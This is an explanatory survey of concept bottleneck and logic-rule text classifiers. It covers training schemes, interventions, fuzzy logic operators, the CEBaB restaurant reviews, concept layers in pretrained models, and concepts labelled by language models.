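# Language Models That Predict by Logical Rules over Concepts Found in Text

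## What is a concept bottleneck, and what do logical rules add to it?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a short list of concepts, which are properties that people can name and check, and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. A text classifier, a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, might use the concepts "good food" and "good service" to predict a star rating. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks without this middle step. They turn words into a label through millions of learned numbers, none of which has a meaning that a reader could look up, so a person who doubts a prediction has little to inspect.

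A restaurant review might read, "The food was delicious, but we waited forty minutes for it and the room was rather loud." A conventional classifier might return only a rating of three stars. A concept bottleneck model would also return its estimates that the food was good, the service poor and the room somewhat noisy. Some of these models compute the label with a logical rule over the concepts, such as "a good restaurant has good food and good service", which a reader can apply by hand.

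### An encoder, a predictor and three ways to train them

Researchers built models of this kind to recognize faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks trained directly from input to label soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its current name. In its model, ŷ = f(g(x)), the concept encoder g maps an input x to a list of concept values, and the task predictor f maps that list to the prediction ŷ. Suppose that for the review above g returns 0.9 for "good food", 0.3 for "good service" and 0.6 for "noisy". Then f receives only these three numbers. By design, a complaint about the bill can affect the prediction only if the list also includes a concept for price.

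Training needs examples that carry concept labels as well as final labels, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, while f separately learns to predict the label from the true, human-annotated concepts. The two parts meet only afterwards, when f starts to receive g's estimates, with errors that never occurred in its own training data. Sequential training removes that mismatch: g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs. If g tends to overestimate the quality of service, f can learn to correct for it. Joint training adjusts both parts at once, by minimizing the following sum over the training examples:

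L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here L_Y measures the error in the label y, L_C measures the error in each concept cⱼ, and the positive number λ sets the weight of the concept errors. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels have less influence on training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

The bottleneck's effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the models graded knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint versions had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint version 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck versions about 24%. The X-ray concepts were the signs that radiologists use to assign the grade, which probably explains why the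 bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on that task.

Joint training recovered most of the lost performance on birds because the label error can change the concepts. The drawback is leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that jointly trained concept values can carry information about the label beyond whether each concept is present.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck also allows interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the prediction. A reader who knows that forty minutes is normal for this restaurant's tasting menu might raise "good service" from 0.3 to 1 and see whether the rating goes up. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted values with the true annotations. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

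How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. When all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, the independent model did best because its predictor had been trained on true concepts, although without intervention it was slightly worse than the other two. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same tradeoff for joint training, which raises accuracy before intervention but makes interventions less effective. In one joint X-ray model, with λ at only 0.01, the concept values matched the real concepts so poorly that inserting the correct ones slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues concluded that label accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well interventions will work.

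An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so setting "good service" to 1 shows what the model would predict with that value, not how the diner would have rated a faster meal. Interventions also require the concepts to be the only route from text to label. If a designer adds a side channel that passes the text itself to f, the words about the forty-minute wait can still lower the predicted rating after someone has set "good service" to 1.

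### What a weighted sum can and cannot express

The simplest task predictor is a weighted sum. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses one for reviews and measures a concept's contribution to a prediction as its value times its weight. With made-up weights of 2 for good food, 1 for good service and −0.5 for noise, the example review scores 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.8. These three terms explain the prediction. Service and noise cancel out, so the score equals the contribution from food.

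A sum like this can give food more weight than service and lower the score for noise, but it cannot make the effect of one concept depend on another. Raising "good food" from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score whether the service was excellent or dreadful. Under the rule "good only if the food and the service are both good", better food should change nothing as long as the service is bad.

With two yes-or-no concepts, a weighted sum can require both by using a cut-off. If each concept has a weight of 1 and the total must exceed 1.5, only restaurants with both will pass. The labels are right, but the explanation still lists two separate contributions, and the reader has to work out from the cut-off that neither is enough alone. With four concepts, sometimes no weights work. Suppose a restaurant counts as good if food and service are both good, or if ambiance and noise level are both good. If F, S,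 A and N are the weights and t is the cut-off, then F + S > t and A + N > t, so the four weights add up to more than 2t. But a restaurant with only good food and good ambiance must fail, and so must one with only good service and a good noise level. So F + A ≤ t and S + N ≤ t, which means the same four weights add up to 2t or less. No weights can meet both conditions.

Measured accuracies also support this, though less clearly. In *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024) put several kinds of predictor on top of a concept layer for restaurant reviews. A linear layer reached 71.43% accuracy, a single decision tree 77.20%, and boosted trees, which combine many small trees, 83.01%. Trees can represent interactions between concepts, but that may not explain the whole gap. The linear model's accuracy had a standard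 deviation of 9.71 points over five runs, which suggests that its training was unstable.

Boosted trees are accurate here, but a large collection of them is hard to read, and so is a second neural network used in their place. A logical rule can express the interaction between concepts in one line.

### Logic with degrees of truth

Ordinary logic has only two truth values, true and false, so it can't express that a room was "rather loud". Two values also don't suit the training of neural networks, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. Fuzzy logic instead uses truth degrees, numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how far a concept holds, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Rules are built from literals, each of which is either a concept, such as "noisy", or its negation, "not noisy".

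Several sets of operators agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1 and differ in between. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, set out two of them, product logic and Gödel logic. Applied to the review, with 0.9 for good food, 0.3 for good service and 0.6 for noisy, they give these results:

| Statement | Product logic | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|
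| good food **and** good service | ab = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| good food **or** good service | a + b − ab = 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.27 = 0.93 | max(0.9, 0.3) = 0.9 |
| **not** noisy | 1 − a = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − a = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

Even small differences between the logics can change the predicted label. Take the rule "good food, and either good service or a room that is not noisy". In product logic, the second half comes to 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58, and the whole rule to 0.9 × 0.58, or about 0.52. In Gödel logic, both the second half and the whole rule come to 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule labels the restaurant good under product logic but not under Gödel logic.

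Both choices have drawbacks. In a product of nonzero degrees, every factor affects the result, so every concept receives a training signal, but long conjunctions get low values. Ten literals at 0.9 each give about 0.35 with the product, compared with 0.9 with the minimum. The minimum is also easy to explain, because the weakest literal alone determines the value. For the same reason, a small change to any other literal has no effect, so that literal receives no training signal. Neither logic behaves classically for degrees between 0 and 1. "Noisy and not noisy" should be false, yet for this review it has a truth degree of 0.24 in product logic and 0.4 in Gödel logic. Barbiero and colleagues used the Gödel operators in their experiments, and De Santis and colleagues followed them.

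### Three places where rules can enter

Neural-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In the text classifiers described here, a network turns the text into truth degrees, and a formula turns the truth degrees into a label. Because the fuzzy operators are arithmetic, training can pass the error in the label back through the formula into the network. The classifiers differ in where the formula comes from.

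A network can generate a new rule for each text, as the Deep Concept Reasoner of Barbiero and colleagues does. It builds its rules from concept embeddings, which are vectors that carry more information about each concept than a truth degree does. Such a local rule can fit the text closely, but a reader who knows the rule for one review still doesn't know the rule for the next.

Training can instead produce one set of global rules for all texts. A person can then read the whole set before the model processes any reviews, but the same rules have to work for every review.

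People can also supply the rules and leave only the concepts to the network. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) sets the rule in advance that a restaurant review's label is the most common value among its concepts. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) starts from a plain-language description of a majority vote over five sentiments. Ties are broken by a set order of priority, except that the output is "conflict" if positive and negative tie for first place. Suppose the example review counts as positive on food, negative on service and noise, unknown on ambiance, and positive on some fifth point. The vote is then two against two, and the output is "conflict". Anyone can check this calculation and see that it questionably counts noise as much as food.

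### The CEBaB reviews

Several of these systems are tested on *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews. It started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote these to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. The concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the text expresses no view. Five crowdworkers labeled each text for its concepts, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. A label counts as the majority label when at least three of the five agree. The example review would be positive on food, negative on service and noise, and unknown on ambiance.

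The rewritten reviews let researchers measure how a concept affects a rating. In a simplified example from Abraham and colleagues, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five. Across the collection, changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. Giving every aspect an equal vote therefore poorly describes how people rate restaurants. The pairs also include a text that reports different service and a human rating of that text, which an intervention inside a model cannot provide.

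No review has versions in both the training and test sets. The inclusive training set has 11,728 texts. The exclusive training set has 1,755 and keeps only one version of each review, so that a model cannot learn the effects of the edits by comparing versions.

Published accuracies on CEBaB are hard to compare because researchers simplify the star ratings in different ways. Abraham and colleagues used the exclusive set to train BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on three versions of the task. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. BERT scored 0.97 when classifying reviews as positive or negative with three-star reviews left out, 0.82 when those reviews formed a neutral class, and 0.70 when each star rating was its own class.

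That is larger than the difference between any two of the systems usually compared. Tan and colleagues report 68.75% accuracy for BERT without concepts and 67.27% with a concept bottleneck. On an augmented version of the data, Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, reports 69.49% without concepts and 69.26% for the final output of a model that also produces rules. De Santis and colleagues, who worked with two or three sentiment classes, report 88.80% without concepts and 88.90% for one of their rule-based models. The figures near 89% come from an easier task, so they do not show that the model is twenty points better than those near 70%. It is more useful to compare each model with the concept-free classifier on the same labels. Tan and colleagues' model loses 1.48 points, Yang's loses 0.23, and De Santis and colleagues' gains 0.10, which is well within the variation between runs. Tasks with the same number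 of classes may not be comparable either. The majority-vote task in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* also has five classes, but they are positive, neutral, negative, unknown and conflict, not stars.

The concepts are similarly simplified. De Santis and colleagues instruct a language model to label each review only 1 or 0 for "good ambiance". A review that never mentions the ambiance gets a 0, just like one that complains about it, so the literal "not good ambiance" is true of both. Missing opinions are common in CEBaB, where 5,883 of the 9,541 texts with noise labels express no view on noise.

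## How is a concept layer built into a pretrained language model?

A pretrained language model has learned from a large body of general text before it is trained on restaurant reviews. Most of what it has learned is in its encoder, the layers that turn a text into a long list of numbers, so a concept layer has to be added without degrading that list. For image networks, Koh and colleagues resized one existing layer to have one unit per concept, then trained each unit to match its concept. The narrow layer itself barely affected accuracy. An ordinary bird classifier had an error rate of 17.5% with a 112-unit layer and 17.3% without it.

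Tan and colleagues argued that the same method would damage a language model. The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, but CEBaB has only four concepts, so an encoder layer cut down to four units would lose most of what it learned in pretraining. They therefore kept the encoder at full width and added a new layer after it. This layer computes each concept value as a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A linear predictor then computes the label from these values.

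The label predictor still receives only a few values, so the bottleneck is as narrow as before. The projection lets the layers before it start fine-tuning with their pretrained weights intact. Tan and colleagues did not train a resized model for comparison, so it is unknown how much damage the projection prevented.

They also kept CEBaB's three values for each concept (positive, negative and unknown), whereas the bird concepts were either present or absent. The model represents each concept as a single number, which puts "unknown" somewhere between positive and negative. A linear predictor therefore treats a review that never mentions the ambiance much like one that calls it middling.

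### Why joint training won, and what it cost

Tan and colleagues tried independent, sequential and joint training on four encoders: BERT, its relative RoBERTa, GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older kind of network with no large-scale pretraining beyond its word vectors. Joint training produced the highest label and concept accuracy. They attribute this to the other two methods freezing the encoder once it has learned the concepts, while joint training keeps adjusting it to concepts and labels together. They say that image models, in contrast, perform about equally well under all three methods. That is true of Koh and colleagues' results on X-rays but not on birds, where joint training was about four points ahead.

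Part of the advantage of joint training may come from leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models with a single concept in the concept layer. Independent and sequential models predicted the label about as well as a predictor that received the true concept, but the joint model appeared to have learned something useful about the label beyond the concept itself. In text, this can happen even when concept accuracy is high. Food values of 0.7 and 0.95 may both count as "positive", but the label predictor receives the exact values, and joint training can use the difference to separate four-star reviews from five-star ones.

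The table gives accuracy in percent for the jointly trained models on human-labeled data. IMDB is a two-class set of movie reviews with concepts such as acting and storyline.

| Encoder | CEBaB, no concepts | CEBaB, with concepts | CEBaB, concept accuracy | IMDB, no concepts | IMDB, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.57 | 56.47 | 86.46 | 68.25 | 68.50 |
| GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | 92.14 | 71.67 | 70.05 |
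| BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | 93.65 | 80.50 | 77.42 |
| RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | 96.12 | 84.10 | 82.33 |

On CEBaB, the pretrained encoders lose between 0.4 and 2.7 points. BERT's concept accuracy is 93.65%, well above the roughly 58% that guessing the most common value of each concept would score. The IMDB results are weak evidence because the training set had 100 reviews and the test set had 50, so one test review changes accuracy by two points.

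The LSTM surprisingly gained almost 16 points on CEBaB, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But the bottleneck may not have caused the gain. Every training review came with four concept labels as well as a rating, and a network without pretraining had the most to learn from them. When Koh and colleagues ran the relevant comparison on birds, a network that learned the concepts as a side task, with no bottleneck, had an error rate of only 16.2%, lower than both the ordinary network and the joint bottleneck. Tan and colleagues report no such control for the LSTM.

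### Correcting a concept with three values

To intervene on a concept, a person has to convert a label such as "negative" into a number that can replace the concept's score. Koh and colleagues faced this problem with their bird model, because its predictor used raw scores, which have no fixed maximum or minimum. They inserted the 95th percentile of a concept's training scores, the value that 95% of the scores fall below, if the concept was present, and the 5th percentile if it was absent. They called the method ad hoc. Tan and colleagues adopted it, using the 95th percentile for positive and the 5th for negative, and added the 50th for unknown.

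They then simulated two kinds of user. An "oracle" always inserted the correct value, while a random user inserted wrong ones, as a careless expert might. The tests used a version of CEBaB enlarged with concepts and labels from ChatGPT. Accuracy rose substantially as the oracle corrected more concepts and fell as the random user replaced more. Two wrong values did little harm to models trained with MixUp, which blends training examples. In one case, a customer praised a bakery but warned of a huge line at lunchtime. The model labeled waiting time unknown and predicted five stars. When waiting time was changed to negative, it correctly predicted four.

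A percentile can correspond to the wrong label when the labels are unbalanced. In the enlarged data, fewer than 5% of the texts are negative about cleanliness, location, menu variety or the waiting area. Even if the encoder ranked every text perfectly, the 5th percentile for these concepts would fall among texts that express no view, so a user who meant "dirty" would insert "unknown". For food, only 46% of the labels are negative or unknown, so the median falls among the positive ones, and setting food to "unknown" inserts a mildly positive value.

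A fixed scale would avoid this. When Koh and colleagues gave the predictor in their joint bird model probabilities instead of raw scores, a user could enter 0 or 1, and interventions worked better. But the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### Into the concepts and back out again

Tan and colleagues' design needs concept labels and a new label predictor. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) wanted to add concepts to a model already in use, without concept labels or a change to the form of its output. They cut the trained network in two and inserted a layer that projects the hidden state (the list of numbers passing through the network at that point) onto a set of concepts and then back.

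Each concept first needs a direction. To find one for "Economy", the method runs the word or a description of it through the first part of the network and scales the result to length 1. For a new text with hidden state *l*, the layer multiplies *l* by every concept direction. Dividing these products by the length of *l* gives cosine similarities, numbers from −1 to 1 that serve as the readable concept scores. If the matrix M holds the concept directions as its rows, the second part of the network receives

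M†M*l*

where M† is the pseudo-inverse of M, which rebuilds a hidden state from the products alone.

In a made-up example, the hidden state is (3, 4, 12) and there are two concepts, Food with direction (1, 0, 0) and Economy with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state's dot products with these directions are 3 for Food and 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for Economy. The hidden state has length 13, so the cosine similarities are about 0.23 and 0.38. From the dot products, the pseudo-inverse rebuilds the hidden state as (3, 4, 0). The 12 is lost because both concept directions have 0 in the third position. If a user halves the Economy product to 2.5 to reduce that concept's influence, the rebuilt state becomes (3, 0.875, 0).

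In the experiments, the hidden state had 384 dimensions and a search algorithm picked 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories, so at least 284 dimensions were lost. To compensate, Bidusa and Markovitch retrained the second part of the network to reproduce the original model's internal vectors at each stage, a step they call welding. They had to keep the first part frozen because the concept directions came from it and would lose their meaning if it changed.

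Adding a concept layer between the fifth and sixth layers of a small six-layer sentence encoder barely changed its accuracy. With task-specific concepts and a newly trained classifier, the modified model reached 91.86% on AG News topics, compared with 91.63% for the original, and 90.84% on Yelp reviews, compared with 90.78%. About one in eighteen of its Yelp predictions still differed from the original model's. With the old classifier, accuracy on Yelp was somewhat lower, at 89.50% with task-specific concepts and 87.66% with general ones.

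The concept names are less well supported than the accuracy. M†M depends only on the space that the concept directions span together, so any other 100 directions spanning that space, with different names, would produce the same hidden states and predictions. Until someone intervenes, the output is the same whether a direction is called "Cuisine" or "Potato museums", both of which are on the Yelp list.

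The evidence from interventions is limited. Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the influence of the concept "Economy" to suit a user who doesn't care about prices. As a proof of concept, they show three reviews whose classification changed from negative to positive, including one that complains about paying $11 for six shrimp. They don't count how many reviews without price complaints also changed.

### Reading concepts at every layer

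*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches small modules that read a model's hidden states without changing them. In its emotion classifier, each of RoBERTa's twelve layers has one module. The module compresses the hidden state of each token (a word or piece of a word), expands it into 56 concept values, and multiplies each value by a learned gate between 0 and 1 that can shut it off for that token. A weighted average over the tokens gives each layer a summary of 56 values, or 672 in all. For each emotion, the prediction head mixes the twelve summaries and takes a weighted sum of the resulting values.

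Training uses no concept labels. The model minimizes its error in predicting each text's label, plus several penalties that favor few active concepts and little duplication among them. After training, two language models propose names for each concept based on the phrases that activate it most strongly, and a third chooses one. When Ranjbar and colleagues had automated reviewers check 300 names against the phrases, 65% passed a strict test. One concept was named "Politics" although its phrases were mostly about sports and injuries. "Concept" therefore has a weaker sense here than in the work of Tan and colleagues, who fixed each concept's meaning first and then trained the model to match it.

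Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the head uses these values by zeroing the ones that most supported a prediction (ten in the emotion task) and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random. The last two columns show how much the probability of the label or missing word fell.

| Task | Measure | Without concepts | With concepts | Drop, targeted removal | Drop, random removal |
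|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions (GoEmotions) | macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| News topics (AG News) | accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Toxic comments | F1, main label | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Missing verb in a sentence | first guess correct | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.316 | 0.004 |

Performance drops slightly for news and toxicity but sharply for emotions, mostly on rare labels. F1 fell by an average of 0.124 for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, but by only 0.029 for the two most common. The penalties did not cause the drop, since a control with the same modules and no penalties scored 0.451. The narrow route to the label seems to be the cause. Ranjbar and colleagues recovered most of the loss by first fine-tuning the encoder on emotions, then freezing it and training the concept modules, which raised macro-F1 to 0.509.

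The removal tests show that much of a prediction rests on ten values out of 672, few enough for a person to look through. In the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though", deleting the top concepts cut the probability of amusement from 0.869 to 0.113. But a big drop is close to guaranteed, because the classification head adds up contributions and the targeted test deletes the largest positive ones. The tests also don't measure whether the names fit the concepts, as Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge. In the emotion task, the control without penalties had an even larger gap between targeted and random removal, 0.368 compared with 0.282, although its concepts overlapped more.

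The modules also allow bulk correction. For toxicity, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the model and trained only a set of multipliers on the concept values and a small offset for each label. Swapping one identity group for another in a comment then changed the toxicity score by 0.24 on average instead of 0.45. F1 on the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

### Where the restriction sits

In a strict bottleneck, everything after the concept layer depends on the concept values alone. Tan and colleagues' model meets this condition because only the label predictor comes after the concepts. A Concept Layer also meets it, although the neural network layers that follow are not interpretable.

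In Gated Concept Adapters, the prediction head receives only concept values, but each layer still passes its full hidden states to the next. If a moderator sets an "insult" concept to zero at the third layer, the fourth layer still receives the full information about the insult, and its own module can pass the concept to the head again. A correction therefore has to be made at every layer where the concept appears.

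Adding a bypass to a concept layer also removes the restriction on the head. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) presents a classifier for hate speech and replies to it, with and without a bypass. The version without one uses only a text's scores on a list of adjectives, which a large language model supplies. The other also uses a transformer's representation of the text, to improve accuracy. Yang justifies the bypass in CLMN similarly, arguing that a concept layer just before the label can lose information.

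A bypass is usually added because the concept list is incomplete, but a model may rely on one even when the list is complete. In the earlier example, a restaurant counts as good if its food and service are both good, or if its ambiance and noise level are both good. No weighted sum of these four concepts can express that rule. With a bypass, the encoder can internally compute whether food and service are both good and pass the result to the predictor as an extra number. A weighted sum that includes this number can express the rule. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) makes this argument with a different logical function.

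Debot and Marra also propose measuring how much a model relies on the bypass by running it twice, once normally and once with the bypass replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, and counting how often the predicted label stays the same. In their tests on images, the label often changed for models trained only for accuracy, including some whose concepts were sufficient for the task. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced the reliance, but the resulting loss of accuracy depended on the task. On photographs of faces, the penalty moved a linear model's largest weights from unnamed bypass values to concepts such as gray hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. In a task that required adding two handwritten digits, the concepts were sufficient, but a linear final step could not compute the sum from them. Linear models were therefore either very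 accurate and wholly dependent on the bypass, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra leave language to future work.

The bypass also makes interventions less effective, because correcting a concept does not change the bypass values. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that learns how the concepts and bypass values vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model shifts the bypass values that usually change with it. The bypass remains unreadable, but it retains less of the concept's old value.

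Debot and Marra include the Deep Concept Reasoner among models with a bypass, even though its final step applies a logical rule to named concepts. The network selects the rule for each input, and that selection can carry information that the concepts leave out.

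## Where do the concepts and their labels come from?

Before training a concept layer, someone has to choose the concepts, label texts with them, and check both the concepts and the labels. People did all three for CEBaB. Many later systems use a language model to choose the concepts and label the texts, which makes checking more important.

### Labels from people

Human concept labels for text take a lot of work because an annotator may have to read a whole document to judge a single concept. For Tan and colleagues, two master's students labeled 200 movie reviews for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and a third expert settled disagreements. The students' labels matched with an F1 score of 85.74%. So even trained people working with four familiar concepts disagree fairly often, and we shouldn't expect a model's labels to match any one person's perfectly.

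Experts can also supply only the list of concepts and let a language model score them. Social scientists compiled adjectives for the hate-speech classifier in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, drawing on research on hate speech and on replies to it. Adjectives describe tone and intent, and they give every concept the same form, whereas free-form lists tend to mix topics such as "personal threats" with stylistic patterns such as irony. The language model scores the adjectives with a probabilistic method that gives the same result every time, whereas a model's written answers can change from run to run. A small classifier then learns which adjectives matter for each class. It reached an average macro-F1 of 0.69 on five datasets and beat the most recent published results on four of them.

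### Labels from a language model, and their errors

Tan and colleagues used ChatGPT to extend both the list of concepts and the labels, in a method they call C³M. They gave it the human-chosen concepts and asked what other features matter in judging a restaurant or a movie. They dropped suggestions that few texts mentioned, such as parking and Wi-Fi, and kept six new restaurant concepts: cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area. To label a text, they showed ChatGPT three human-labeled examples (one positive, one negative, one unknown) and then asked about the new text. ChatGPT labeled the CEBaB reviews for the new concepts and 3,000 Yelp reviews for all ten concepts.

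Where texts had both ChatGPT and human labels, the two agreed on 78.7% of the texts for service, 77.9% for food, 77.7% for noise and 69.2% for ambiance. On movies, agreement ranged from 60.5% for emotional arousal to 73.0% for acting. Since 78.7% of the texts have the label "unknown" for noise, a program that always answered "unknown" for noise would have done slightly better than ChatGPT.

Those results date from 2023, and newer work reports better ones. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators followed written definitions to label 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. Classifiers based on a language model reached 92% accuracy on both concepts, but the test included only examples with confident human labels, so it left out many of the hard cases.

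To keep ChatGPT's mistakes from spoiling the training, Tan and colleagues use MixUp to blend examples in pairs. For two texts *i* and *j*, let z be the encoder's output, c the concept labels and y the rating. The method draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

λ′ = max(λ, 1 − λ)

ẑ = λ′zᵢ + (1 − λ′)zⱼ

ĉ = λ′cᵢ + (1 − λ′)cⱼ

ŷ = λ′yᵢ + (1 − λ′)yⱼ

Suppose λ′ is 0.8, a person labeled the food in the first review positive, and ChatGPT labeled the food in the second negative. The blended example is 80% the first review and 20% the second, and its target for food is 80% positive and 20% negative. If ChatGPT was wrong about the second review, the error makes up only a fifth of the target. The partner *j* can come from either source. Because λ′ is at least 0.5, text *i* makes up at least half of each blend, so the blend counts as mainly human-labeled or mainly machine-labeled depending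 on the source of *i*. The total loss is L_human + τL_machine, where each part is the usual joint loss. The best value of τ was 1, which gives the two losses equal weight, so any protection against errors in the machine labels had to come from the blending.

On the enlarged restaurant data, the models had these accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | No concepts | Concepts, no MixUp | Concepts and MixUp | Concept accuracy, no MixUp | Concept accuracy, MixUp |
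|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 43.34 | 54.54 | 59.67 | 83.46 | 88.75 |
| GPT-2 | 67.26 | 63.57 | 65.54 | 90.17 | 93.58 |
| BERT | 71.81 | 68.23 | 70.58 | 89.64 | 94.43 |
| RoBERTa | 73.12 | 69.85 | 72.88 | 91.45 | 96.30 |

The bottleneck lowered BERT's score by 3.58 points without MixUp and by 1.23 points with it. Noisy labels could plausibly explain the difference, but MixUp can also help a network trained on clean labels, and Tan and colleagues report no concept-free model trained with MixUp. The extra data also helped little overall. On the original CEBaB data, with four concepts and only human labels, the bottleneck lowered BERT's score by 1.48 points.

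Six of the ten concepts have only ChatGPT's labels, even in the test set, so the concept accuracies for those six measure how well a small model imitates ChatGPT. Always guessing the most common value of each concept would score about 73%.

### Using errors to find new concepts

A list of concepts made in advance can only contain what its author thought of. The Text Bottleneck Model, from *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), starts with an empty list and uses the classifier's errors to extend it. Suppose the list has only food quality and atmosphere. A three-star review that praises both but complains about a short menu has the same concept values as a five-star review that praises everything, so no predictor can tell them apart from those values. The system looks for such cases and shows them to GPT-4,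 which might propose "menu variety" as a new concept. A second prompt refines the concept's definition. The concept stays on the list if the retrained classifier improves by a set margin on 100 random training texts. The system repeats this process for 30 rounds.

Each concept comes with a question, a set of allowed answers, a guide to choosing among them, and a number for each answer (+1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 otherwise). GPT-4 answers the questions for every text, including each new text at prediction time, and quotes the passages that support its answers. A linear or logistic regression turns the numbers into a prediction.

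The tests covered twelve datasets, mostly with 250 training and 250 test texts each. The system averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment tasks, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten examples in its prompt and 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The comparison with GPT-4 is the fairest, because the system also uses GPT-4 to read the texts. BERT scored 79.1%, but it had to learn the task from 250 examples. On six tasks outside sentiment, the system averaged 74.5%, GPT-4 76.5% and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 82.3%. The system trailed the best model by the most on fake news, where it scored 75.5% against 95.0%.

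Wrong concept values probably explain part of that gap. GPT-4's answers matched crowdworkers' answers to the same questions 82.4% of the time on average for CEBaB but only 57.1% for fake news. For the concept "Fact Checking", GPT-4 answered that texts could be verified even though it had no outside sources. Ludan and colleagues also suggest that concepts in this domain depend on each other. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it. A logical rule could express that dependence, but it would still need correct values for both concepts.

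Three of the researchers then reviewed the concepts found for six of the datasets. They judged only 1% irrelevant, but found that 25% repeated an earlier concept and 15% leaked the label by restating the classification question. On Yelp, adding the concept "Customer Recommendation" unsurprisingly reduced the error sharply, since whether a customer recommends a restaurant is close to the star rating itself.

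The method is also expensive, because the number of GPT-4 calls grows with the number of texts and concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025), a system for structuring clinical notes, criticizes the method's repeated rounds and small test sets, and extracts all its features in one step. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) reduces the cost of prediction by training a small predictor for each concept. A large model specifies the concepts and their dependencies once per task and labels the training texts from which the predictors learn.

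### A search that can also drop concepts

A Text Bottleneck Model never removes a concept it has accepted, and each prompt has room for only a few misclassified texts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which keeps the number of concepts fixed and repeatedly tries to replace one. BC-LLM first reduces each text to key phrases. It then removes a concept, splits the data at random into parts A and B, and finds the phrases in A that best predict the labels given the remaining concepts. A language model uses these phrases to propose replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?", and then answers each proposed question for every text.

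Part B decides whether the new concept stays. In the simplest version, with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

min{ p(y_B | y_A, new list) / p(y_B | y_A, old list), 1 }

where y_A and y_B are the labels in the two parts. A list that makes the held-out labels more probable always replaces the old one. A list that makes them only 0.3 times as probable still has a 30% chance, which lets the search leave a mediocre list that no single replacement would improve. Because the model never saw a summary of part B, a concept that merely fits quirks of part A is unlikely to survive.

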